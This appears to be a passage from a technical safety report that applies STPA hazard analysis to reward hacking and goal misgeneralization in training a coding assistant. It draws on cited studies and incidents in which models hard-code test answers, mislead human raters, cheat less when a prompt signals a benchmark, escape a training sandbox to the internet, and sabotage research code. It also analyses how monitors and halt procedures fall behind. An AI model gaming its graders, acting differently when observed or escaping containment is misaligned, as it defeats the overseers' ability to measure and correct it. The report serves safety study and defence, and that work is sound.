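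After training, the model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for. They often passed every test a student wrote. In one case, the trained model's code did so while passing only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the model before training. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on a correct reward instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

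These were 7-billion-parameter models, much weaker than current ones, and the raters had little time. People can still make similar mistakes with newer models. Peralice skimmed the runs of Fable 5.2 that an automated grader had marked as cheating, found the model's account of its work convincing, and suspected a bug in the grader. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's account differed from those in its code, in ways that changed what the solution did.

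### How optimization magnifies a grading error

The size of a grader's mistake does not by itself determine how much damage it does. In the coding assistant's training run, the optimizer raises the same quantity as the pipeline built by Haque and colleagues:

J = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model, π, near the reference model, π_ref. If the optimizer could reach the highest possible J, the result would be this model:

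π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all answers to a request add up to 1. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove a more general version that includes a safety constraint. Without the constraint, the proof is short. Rearranging the formula expresses r in terms of π\*, and substituting this into J gives, for each request,

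J = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so J is highest there.

Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales. Suppose the assistant has a 0.1 percent chance of hacking a task before reinforcement learning. The hack deserves no higher score than the other answers, but the grader scores it one unit higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this moderate error means that raters would choose the hack over an equally good honest answer 73 percent of the time instead of half the time.

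| β | Factor by which the odds of the hack rise | Probability of the hack at π\* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.73% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% |

The grader makes the same mistake in every row. The team might reasonably regard the resulting behavior as minor at β = 0.5, but at β = 0.1 the assistant does almost nothing else. These probabilities are for the end point of ideal training, and a real run may stop well before it.

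A large β does not protect completely, because some errors are much bigger than one unit. If a hack starts with a probability of one in a million and the grader over-scores it by 10 units, its probability rises to 99.8 percent even at β = 0.5. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a KL penalty can fail badly when the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. They propose replacing KL with a related measure, Rényi divergence, which penalizes very large increases in an answer's probability more heavily.

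A loss scenario in the STPA is therefore incomplete if it mentions only the grader. LS-2 may lead to an occasional bad session or to a model that hacks nearly every time, depending on the KL penalty that the training team sets. The analyst should connect LS-2 to UCA-6, the entry for a weak penalty, even though a different controller is responsible for the penalty.

The mathematics doesn't determine how the true quality of the work changes during optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran early experiments on this question in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human raters would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its preferences as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one, then optimized language models against the smaller models' scores. This let them track both the score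 being optimized and the true score.

They tried reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With d as the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, and a and b as constants fitted separately for each method, the true score R followed these formulas:

- best-of-n: R = d · (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·log d)

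In both cases the true score rises and then falls. According to the formulas, it peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. LS-4 is dangerous because the score in use keeps climbing after that peak, so a team that watches only this score sees no sign that the true score is falling.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, because it made the true score level off sooner but didn't improve it at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds generally, the penalty limits how far the model moves without steering it away from the grader's errors.

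Reward hacking can still occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences. An analyst who removes the reward model from the control structure still has to explain how errors in the raters' preferences reach the model being trained.

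A recent update of this work gives the team some guidance on how far to optimize. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of truth and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the improvement over the starting model is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance that the team allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization brings no more improvement and risks making the work worse. The logarithm makes extra comparisons a weak remedy. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the attainable improvement by only about 41 percent.

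### When a sensor becomes a target

The phrase "inadequate feedback" fits LS-1 and LS-4, in which someone lacks a fact, but only loosely describes LS-2 and LS-3. The narrower causal factors explain more, because each leads to something the company can change. To that extent, STPA does more than rename reward hacking. The company can show raters the commands (LS-1), give them more time and a button that reruns the tests (LS-2), write tests with inputs that vary from session to session (LS-3), and give the team a measurement other than the reward (LS-4).

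Several of these repairs add or improve a sensor. Once a sensor's measurement becomes part of the score, training favours any change to the assistant that raises the measurement, even if the increase is an error. Most systems that engineers analyze with STPA don't change in this way. A wheel-speed sensor can mislead the autobrake, but the wheels don't change from one landing to the next in whatever way improves the reading.

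Suppose the company discovers the payroll hack and adds 100 inputs to the tests. Code that stores only five answers now fails, but code that stores all 105 still passes, and the 2,900-line compiler in SpecBench shows that an agent may do this. If the company adds a reward model to detect stored answers, the optimizer will favour stored answers that the model doesn't detect.

STPA partly accounts for this. Its controlled processes can include people, who also change their behaviour to suit a measurement. For security, the handbook adds the question of how an adversary could spoof or tamper with feedback, and an analyst who asked this about the assistant would soon notice the editable test files. The question is still an imperfect fit, because the company's own optimizer produces the misleading feedback, whether or not the assistant intends to mislead anybody. It also doesn't prompt the analyst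 to ask about β, which can turn a rare error into the normal behaviour.

However, a company can keep some sensors out of the score. It can use some tests for the reward and others only for monitoring, as Zhao and colleagues did with their held-out tests. It can also have programmers read transcripts without passing their verdicts to the optimizer. The sensors left out would be much more like an ordinary wheel-speed sensor, and they would address LS-4 directly.

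This protection weakens if the team uses the results to choose what to keep. If it trains 20 versions of the assistant and releases the one with the best held-out result, it has optimized somewhat against the held-out tests. Best-of-n selection gives a rough estimate of the amount of optimization. By the formula Gao and colleagues use, the KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 2 nats for 20 independent versions. In the worked example, the move to a 96 percent hacking rate is about 6.4 nats. Occasional selection by people therefore applies much less optimization than a full training run, but it has some effect.

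A monitoring sensor can make the same mistakes as the grader even if it is kept out of the reward. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the students' judgments never entered the reward, which was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the set and 0 otherwise. But the students also relied on a few simple tests, so programs that exploited the reward tended to fool them too. A held-out set of similar unit tests could fail in the same way, so the monitoring sensor needs to make different mistakes from the grader.

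The assistant may also behave differently when it is being measured. In one test environment, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent after peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. If Fable 5.2 can recognize a monitoring test as a test, the test might therefore detect only about a fifth of the cheating that occurs elsewhere, even if its result never affects the reward.

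## Delayed feedback and delayed intervention during training

A grader or monitor can give accurate information too late, and the people who receive it can then take too long to act. For example, a training team might read transcripts for the first time in weeks, find that the assistant has been rigging tests, and then spend three days discussing whether to halt the run.

The phrase "delayed control" covers both delays that help to cause reward hacking and delays that only give it time to spread.

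### Where the loop loses time

| Delay | Example | Can it start reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences appear after the rating | A rater approves payroll code that first goes wrong three months later | Yes |
| Labels lag behind the model | Raters compare sessions from a checkpoint that is 100 updates old | Yes |
| The reward model fits an older policy | The team trains the reward model once and uses it for the rest of the phase | Yes |
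| Evaluations run only at intervals | The team reads transcripts every 50 updates | No |
| People need time to decide | Two managers disagree about whether an alarm is genuine | No |
| A halt or rollback takes time | The software finishes its current batch before it stops | No |

The entry in the last column depends on what would change if one delay were removed and everything else stayed the same. If some outputs would get different scores, the delay helps explain why training favours the wrong ones. If the only change is that somebody would step in sooner, the updates would have favoured the hack anyway, and the delay affects only how far the hack spreads.

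Delayed feedback is worth distinguishing from missing feedback because the two need different repairs, even though the rater lacks the information in both cases. If a rater's screen leaves out the assistant's commands, the company can add them today, but it has to wait for next month's payroll errors or predict them.

### Why a strong correction needs fresh information

Delay can also turn a sensible correction into a harmful one. Suppose the assistant's summaries are too long, and the team adjusts the grading rules after each round of training to shorten them. Let x(t) be the excess length after round t. Each adjustment removes a fraction K of the excess that the team last measured, and that measurement is d rounds old:

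x(t+1) = x(t) − K·x(t−d)

With a fresh measurement (d = 0) and K = 1, the excess disappears in one round. If the measurement is one round old and the excess is 1 for the first two rounds, it then goes 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and repeats this cycle forever. The team keeps correcting a problem it has already corrected, so the summaries become too short, then too long again. If the measurement is two rounds old and the excess is 1 for the first three rounds, it then goes 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4, and the swings keep growing.

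The excess dies away from every starting point only if

0 < K < 2cos(dπ/(2d+1))

At the upper limit, a swing neither grows nor shrinks. It has the form x(t) = zᵗ, where z is a complex number of size 1 and angle θ. Substituting this into the equation gives zᵈ(z − 1) = −K. The two sides have the same angle when θ = π/(2d+1) and the same size when K = 2sin(θ/2), which equals the limit above.

| Age of the measurement, in rounds | Largest stable K |
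|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.15 |

When the delay d is long, the strongest safe correction is close to π/(2d+1), so doubling the delay roughly halves that limit. A team with old measurements has to make weaker corrections or get newer measurements.

The equation illustrates this principle but does not model a training run. It has one quantity, a fixed delay and a process that responds in exact proportion to the correction, while a language model has billions of weights and its response to a new grading rule is hard to predict. When reward hacking occurs, the team also usually makes no correction until somebody notices it, rather than overcorrecting.

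### Ratings that come before the consequences

When a rater judges an answer before its consequences are known, the rating depends on what the rater expects to happen, and the answer can shape that expectation. For example, a customer who asks a shopping assistant whether a television has a certain feature will be happier with "yes" than with "I don't know", at least until the television arrives. If the customer rates the conversation before then, training favours the confident "yes" whether or not it is true.

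In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated what would plausibly happen after a conversation and showed this to the rater before asking for a rating. They tested the method on assistants that gave advice about products, restaurants and online courses. Training on immediate ratings could make the assistants systematically misleading. Training with simulated hindsight served users substantially better, including when people did the evaluation.

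They also proved that hindsight weakens the incentive to mislead even when the simulated outcomes come from the AI model's own predictions. The rater judges an outcome instead of guessing one, so making the rater optimistic raises an answer's rating less. The result is surprising because a model that misleads raters might be expected to produce misleading simulations too.

For the payroll function, the company could run the code on a year of invented shifts and show the rater the payslips. A rater who sees underpaid employees will mark the session down. The simulation helps only if it includes shifts that the code gets wrong. It also becomes part of the grader, so if the assistant produces the simulation and the optimizer rewards the assistant for pleasing outcomes, training will favour simulations that make the code look better than it is.

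The company could instead wait a month so that raters can see what happened. Their ratings would be better informed about late consequences, but they would lag further behind the model because they would describe a month-old version of the assistant.

### Reward models that fall behind

Labels are already out of date when the team first uses them, because raters need time to compare sessions and the team needs time to train the reward model on the results. If this takes 100 updates to the assistant and the team refreshes the reward model every 300, the comparisons behind any score are between 100 and 400 updates old. During those updates, the optimizer has been moving the assistant towards whatever the reward model overrates.

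A reward model goes out of date much as the catalyst test at Moerdijk did, except that the reward model's own scores drive the change that makes it outdated. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes a related problem with monitors. When a company upgrades its coding agent, the monitors are still calibrated to the previous model, so a gap is expected to open overnight.

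CA-6, refreshing the reward model, is the control action meant to deal with this. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how well repeated refreshes work, using AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human raters' preferences. In each round they collected new comparisons, retrained the reward model and optimized the language model again. They varied how comparisons carried over between rounds, which reward models supplied the score and which version of the language model each round started from.

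Overoptimization tended to shrink over the rounds as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, although later rounds brought smaller improvements. This supports treating an old reward model as a cause of reward hacking, since updating it reduced the problem.

The starting version also mattered. Restarting from the base policy in every round was reliable but limited how far optimization could go. With other ways of choosing the starting version, the policy often failed to recover from overoptimization in an early round. A late refresh can therefore fix the reward model without fixing the model it trained. This may be because a model that has almost stopped writing honest solutions produces few for the new reward model to score highly.

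### How far hacking spreads before a run stops

A small calculation shows the effect of slow checks and slow decisions. Suppose the assistant starts by hacking in 0.1 percent of its training sessions, and each update raises the odds of a hack by 5 percent:

odds(n) = odds(0) × 1.05ⁿ

The team checks the assistant every 50 updates, raises an alarm if it hacks in at least 5 percent of sessions, and needs another 50 updates to stop the run. The check at update 50 shows a rate of 1.1 percent, so the team raises no alarm. The rate passes 5 percent at update 82, but the next check is at update 100, when the rate is already 12 percent. The run stops at update 150, when the assistant is hacking in about 60 percent of sessions.

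| Updates between checks | Updates from alarm to stop | Run stops at update | Hacking rate when it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 150 | 60% |
| 10 | 50 | 140 | 48% |
| 50 | 10 | 110 | 18% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 12% |

In this table, reacting faster helps more than checking more often, but this is partly by chance, because the rate passed 5 percent only 18 updates before a scheduled check. Under the slowest schedule, the run would have stopped at a rate of about 38 percent if the rate had passed 5 percent just before a check, and about 87 percent if it had passed just after one. To find the worst-case delay, an analyst should add the full interval between checks to the reaction time.

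Lowering the alarm threshold can partly make up for slow checking and reaction. With the threshold at 1 percent, the alarm on the slowest schedule comes at update 50 and the run stops at update 100, when the hack rate is 12 percent. Checking and reacting five times as fast with the higher threshold gives the same result. But the lower threshold would require the team to read more transcripts. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hack, the team needs to read about 60 transcripts when the rate is 5 percent and about 300 when it is 1 percent.

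Whether 50 updates is a long time depends on how fast the hacking grows. If the odds of hacking grow by 5 percent per update, they double about every 14 updates. If they grow by 0.1 percent, the rate in the earlier example of cumulative updates, they double about every 693 updates. At that rate, the slowest schedule would stop the run at 5.4 percent.

The calculation assumes that the odds of hacking grow at a constant rate, but real training does not guarantee this. When the hacking rate is 0.1 percent and each batch has 100 sessions, about nine batches in ten contain no hack to reinforce. Growth may also speed up. In the simplest textbook version of policy-gradient learning, with two possible answers and averaged updates, the logarithm of the odds grows in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the hacking rate, so it grows nearly 50 times as fast at 5 percent as at 0.1 percent. A team would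 then see almost no hacking for a long time and have very little time to react once it became noticeable.

Growth can also level off early if only some tasks allow a hack, in which case the calculation exaggerates the danger.

It assumes, too optimistically, that the team measures the hacking rate exactly. If the monitor detects only half of all hacks, the alarm under the fastest schedule comes one check later, and the run stops at 18 percent instead of 12. If the monitor detects none, no schedule helps.

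### Published response times

Developers rarely publish how long they take to intervene. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI and concern security, mainly models that gain access to systems they should not reach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to slower, more expensive automated investigators.

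OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to prove the alarm false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Together, these limits allow about an hour between the system flagging the activity and the teams pausing it, though they are targets rather than measured times.

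*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* gives slow decision procedures as one reason for a late stop command. The rule for the second half hour addresses this by requiring a pause when a disagreement is unresolved. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, by contrast, was launched despite testers' unresolved doubts.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research workloads, including the sessions a model produces for training, and halts model output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to stop a job. Output also stops if Control Room itself goes down. Halting output stops the model's actions, and soon stops reinforcement learning too, because there are no new sessions to learn from.

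Those 35 seconds are about 1 percent of an hour-long response, so cutting them to five would make almost no difference. Most of the time that could be saved is spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

In September 2026, an agent reached the internet from a training sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated, and ran for 2.5 hours before OpenAI stopped it, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. Probably in response to the same incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This account comes from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which EconoTimes summarized in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. By November, the system alerted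 security staff and paused the work automatically if a model reached the internet, so the pause no longer had to wait for a human decision.

Automatic pauses suit this case because reaching the internet is a definite event. Deciding whether an assistant understands the task but has written code only for the tests takes judgement, and a program that halted training whenever it flagged this behaviour might stop many healthy runs.

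The published times are of little use for judging reward hacking, because an assistant that stores the five expected payroll figures doesn't leave its sandbox or steal data. It could keep hacking for weeks without starting the 30-minute clock. The clock also starts only when the monitoring system flags something, which can take much longer than 30 minutes. Until August 2026, OpenAI did not apply this type of monitoring to every training run that used tools. Wider monitoring takes substantial computing, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 percent of the inference computing being monitored.

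A team also has to convert the delay from minutes to updates before using it in a calculation like the one above. If an update takes five minutes, an hour's delay allows 12 updates, and at 5 percent growth per update the odds of hacking rise by a factor of 1.8. If an update takes 30 seconds, the same hour allows 120 updates, and the odds rise by a factor of about 350.

Analysts may also respond more slowly as their workload grows. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* warns that they will have more agent sessions to review in the same amount of time. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have described reviewing agent activity after a session ends, so a warning may arrive after an engineer has merged the agent's code. It recommends that developers measure and report the time from alert to intervention, sharing sensitive details only with an auditor.

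### When rollback makes delay less serious

Because a training team saves checkpoints, it can come close to restoring an earlier state of the system, which nobody could have done for the Moerdijk reactor after it exploded. If the team stops the run at update 150 and restores the weights from update 0, it matters little whether the hacking rate had reached 12 or 60 percent, because either way the company loses the computing time for 150 updates and nobody outside it is harmed.

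Unlike in most processes that engineers analyze with STPA, a slow halt in a well-isolated training run may only waste money. This difference disappears in several situations, and a long delay makes some of them more likely.

Rollback fails if the hacking began before the oldest checkpoint was saved. Suppose the company saves a checkpoint every 10 updates and keeps the latest five. When the run stops at update 150, the oldest checkpoint is from update 110, when the assistant already hacked in 18 percent of sessions. The automatic rollback that Haque and colleagues built replaces its saved copy after every successful update, so it can undo only the latest update.

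A checkpoint that looks clean may also contain the habit at a rate too low to raise the alarm (UCA-9). In the example, the team might choose update 50 because that check raised no alarm, although the assistant was already hacking in 1.1 percent of sessions. If training resumes from there with the same graders, the rate passes 5 percent again after 32 more updates. Restarting from the original weights with those graders would eventually produce the same result. Rollback undoes training's effect on the weights, but the team still has to correct the grader.

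Training changes more than the weights. When Haque and colleagues' software restores the weights, it also resets the optimizer's running averages, which would otherwise carry information from the discarded updates into the next ones. If the team updated its reward model using sessions from the hacking period, or saved some of those sessions as examples for supervised fine-tuning, restoring the assistant does not revert the reward model or remove the examples. The company's engineers might also have used the assistant to edit the tests for version 2. In these cases, a slow halt that only allowed reward hacking to grow in one training run can become a cause of it in another.

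A rollback also can't undo anything the model has done outside the training run. An agent with internet access for 2.5 hours can copy data or change someone else's system, and restoring older weights reverses neither. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments. Releasing a model creates the same problem on a larger scale. If customers have used the faulty payroll code for three months, withdrawing the assistant doesn't correct the code or pay their employees.

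Finally, a rollback discards good changes along with bad ones, and the longer the delay, the more good changes are lost. This is why OpenAI went back only as far as March when it restored an earlier GPT-4o. A team that finds a problem after a day can discard that day's training without losing much. After two months, it will be tempted to keep the latest checkpoint and try to train the behavior out, but Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that this may not work.

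## Goal misgeneralization when the training feedback is correct

Faster checks and halts do little about H-2 (goal misgeneralization) because the training scores are correct, so the team has no reason to stop the run. "Inadequate feedback" can explain H-2 only if it means something other than wrong scores.

### The coin at the end of the level

The classic demonstration of goal misgeneralization uses a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and collects a coin, which is the only way to score. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels where the coin was elsewhere. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

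The agent might have learned to run right, or to run to the wall at the end. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The agent also had a critic, a component that estimates how many points are still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. So the part of the agent that chooses actions had learned the wrong goal of running right, while the critic had learned the wrong goal of reaching the wall, even though both were trained together on the same correct rewards.

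Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. To see how so few levels can matter, suppose the coin is worth 10 points and an agent that always runs to the end hits a moved coin by accident half the time. It then averages 9.9 points per level, against 10 for an agent that goes for the coin. The gap is only 1 percent, but it always favours the same agent, and training repeats the comparison many times.

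*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term so that it also covers systems trained without rewards. A model misgeneralizes its goal if, in a new setting, it has the capabilities that the intended goal requires but its behaviour fits a different goal instead. The model counts as capable if developers could quickly tune it to do the task well.

In one example, the language model Gopher had to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking the user for the unknown values. Its prompt contained ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. Given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. This behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question before answering, and so were all ten examples.

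The coding assistant meets the definition too. It can raise the overtime rate, and in the payroll example it did so before the old test failed.

### Why the scores cannot choose between two goals

Let f₁ be a policy that does what the customer asked, and f₂ one that gets the tests to pass. Suppose they give the same answers, with the same probabilities, to every request x in the training set D. A grader's total for a policy f has the form

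S(f) = Σ s(x, f(x)), summed over x in D

Every term is the same for both policies, so S(f₁) = S(f₂). This holds for any scoring rule s, including a perfect one.

Something else has to decide which policy training produces. Shah and colleagues name the model's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others, and chance, such as the random values its weights start with. A comparison with Bayes' rule may help, although gradient training only loosely resembles it:

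P(goal 1 | data) / P(goal 2 | data) = [P(goal 1) / P(goal 2)] × [P(data | goal 1) / P(data | goal 2)]

If both goals predict the training data equally well, the last factor is 1, and the odds after training are the odds before it.

The KL penalty also doesn't distinguish the intended goal from another goal that fits the training feedback equally well. Training software normally measures the model's distance from the reference model on training requests, so the penalty doesn't directly constrain behavior on other kinds of requests.

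*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity and proves that training in an ambiguous environment may result in goal misgeneralization. The paper also discusses an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which says that an agent that stays capable under a wide range of changes must have learned how its environment works. Because that theorem takes the agent's goal as given, evidence that the assistant understands payroll software is not evidence about what it will use that understanding for.

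In practice the tie between the goals is often only approximate. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples, with shields available as protection against monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. The training data contained the information needed to tell the goals apart, since the agent got points for apples and never for shields, but an agent that overvalued shields still did well in training. Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem.

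More training on the same tasks might eventually overcome a weak signal but can't break an exact tie, so the two problems need different repairs.

### What random tests can miss

Testing has a similar limit. Suppose f₁ and f₂ differ on one request in 10,000, and the team tests the assistant on 10,000 requests drawn at random from those that customers send. The chance that none of them shows the difference is

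(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

If the policies differ on about one request in 10,000, a team that runs 10,000 tests has a 37 percent chance of missing the difference. For a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the team needs about 30,000 tests. If customers then send a million requests, the policies will differ on about 100 of them.

This is the favourable case because it assumes that the test requests resemble real use. If the team takes them from the training collection, it will miss the difference however many it runs. A programmer who suspects the problem could write one payroll repository with an outdated test and probably confirm it that afternoon.

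### The loss scenarios

When the analyst tries to write loss scenarios for H-2, they find that none of the control actions listed so far covers the training team's choice of tasks, which creates the tie. The analyst has to go back and add **CA-10: choose the training tasks**, with the entry **UCA-12: The training team supplies only tasks on which the tests and the request agree [H-2]**. The analyst also numbers the stricter version of the promotion entry, as **UCA-13: The release authority promotes a checkpoint that puts passing a test ahead of the request [H-2]**.

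| | Loss scenario | STPA causal factor |
|---|---|---|
| LS-5 | The training team supplies only tasks on which the tests and the request agree [UCA-12]. Nobody has asked which other goals would earn the same scores, and the scores look good and are correct, so nothing prompts the question. | The necessary feedback does not exist |
| LS-6 | The release authority promotes a checkpoint that developers have tested only under training-like conditions [UCA-10]. It believes that the assistant does what customers ask, because the assistant did so in every evaluation. | The controller's process model is incorrect |
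| LS-7 | The release authority promotes a checkpoint that puts passing a test ahead of the request [UCA-13]. The team did evaluate it on conflicting tests, but it recognized the evaluation and behaved differently there. | The sensor reports correct but misleading information |

If the team repairs LS-5 by adding repositories in which an old test contradicts the request, it also has to write new tests from the request and grade with those. The existing unit tests include the old test, so grading with them would give a full score for restoring the old rate. The assistant would then learn through reward hacking the same behavior it might otherwise have learned through misgeneralization.

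LS-6 resembles two scenarios in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. In one, the developers believe that they have optimized a model for X, but the reward function specifies something slightly different, X′, and their tests do not distinguish the two. In the other, the developers believe that the model pursues X, but a mesa-optimizer that formed during training pursues Y, and evaluation before deployment doesn't reveal it. (A mesa-optimizer is a learned process inside a model that searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own.)

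The second scenario matches H-2 more closely, but it is too narrow because it assumes an inner optimizer. Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, so an analyst who found no inner optimizer in the coding assistant might wrongly rule the scenario out. In both scenarios, the tests missed the difference, but the analyst still has to work out which test would have caught it.

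### Whether "inadequate feedback" explains anything here

No training set covers every condition, so after any failure in new conditions an analyst can truthfully write that feedback from those conditions was missing. It was missing for the delivery drone that Senczyszyn and colleagues tested in strong wind, whose problem was a loss of competence. It is also missing when a model generalizes well. A CoinRun agent that happened to learn the right goal would have received the same rewards in training as one that learned the wrong goal. Used this broadly, "missing feedback" does not distinguish goal misgeneralization from other failures in new conditions, or from successful generalization.

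An explanation is more useful when it names a condition of training. "The agent never met a coin away from the end of the level" implies that adding such levels would change what the agent learns, and the 2 percent experiment supports this prediction. Similarly, "The team never gave the assistant a test that contradicted the request" implies that adding such tests would change what the assistant learns, which somebody could check now by training an assistant with them.

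Language models provide evidence that such explanations lead to repairs. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that a range of frontier and open models had picked up unintended patterns from their post-training data, including a habit of rejecting true claims. The data included examples of rejecting false claims, as the developers intended, but the model had learned to reject too much. Either removing some of those examples or adding examples of accepting true claims reduced the habit. The paper attributes such problems partly to developers assembling datasets from many sources, each with its own purpose, without necessarily auditing the whole. STPA is good at finding this kind of coordination fault.

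The condition is hard to name beforehand. STPA prompts the analyst to ask what information each controller needs, and "which other goals would score equally well on these tasks?" is a natural version of that question, but the method has no procedure for answering it. Langosco and colleagues offer some hints, since they expect a model to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that it achieves more often during training. In one of their games, the agent scored only by opening chests, which required keys. After training where keys were scarce, it kept collecting keys even when there were far more than it could use.

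The second hint fits the coding assistant fairly well. The assistant receives test results many times in a session, but nothing in the session shows whether the customer got what they wanted. An analyst could have listed "get the tests to pass" first among the suspected goals for that reason alone.

Other results would have been hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding unclear cases, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Before the experiment, an analyst could have listed "yellow things" and "lines" as candidate goals but would have had little basis for choosing between them.

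A different learning method can also change which goal an agent learns. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the ACE algorithm continued learning in levels where the coin had been moved. It received no reward information in those levels, but it learned to go for the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a method that concentrates training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. This gives more weight to levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, even if there are only a few, but the training set must contain some.

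### When the same answers teach something different

Some experiments on language models changed what a model learned without changing the answers or the rewards. An analyst using STPA could respond to the argument so far by saying that choosing better tasks would settle whatever the scores don't, but these experiments are harder to account for.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a small model on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the value one test expected, and the model learned to cheat. They then repeated the training with the same solutions but added a line to each problem asking for code that worked only on the given test. When the line was removed after training, this second model cheated less than the first and wrote more correct solutions. With two of the four added lines they tried, it did better than the model before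 any fine-tuning.

In another of their settings, the training answers were all true. Users proposed correct solutions to an arithmetic problem, and the model learned to praise them, confirm the solution and work through it. It then also confirmed wrong solutions. This is a very small-scale example of goal misgeneralization in a language model, since "agree with the user" and "agree if the user is right" produce the same answers when the user is always right. Adding a line that told the model the user was correct usually reduced the effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

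These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which has no rewards. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar result for reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model knowledge of reward hacks and trained it in coding environments that Anthropic used for its real models. The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave in ways that no grader had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage research code. When the training instructions presented hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack and was rewarded for it, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

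Because those graders rewarded hacks, the experiment is not a pure case of goal misgeneralization. It fits a combination that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes, in which developers specify the goal imperfectly and the model then generalizes badly from it.

In the control diagram, the runs with and without the changed instruction differ only by a line of text in the request. The graders apply the same rule, and the optimizer works in the same way. The analyst can record that line under CA-10, as part of the tasks, but can't predict its effect from the diagram. A reader who thinks in terms of commands and signals would expect a model that practises cheating on request to cheat more afterwards.

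A plausible explanation is that the updates do little to strengthen a general tendency to cheat if the instruction already makes cheating likely. Wichers and colleagues found some support for this. Instructions that brought out the bad behaviour more strongly before training tended to work better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, none of the instructions brought out any cheating before training, so they could not make the comparison, but the method still worked.

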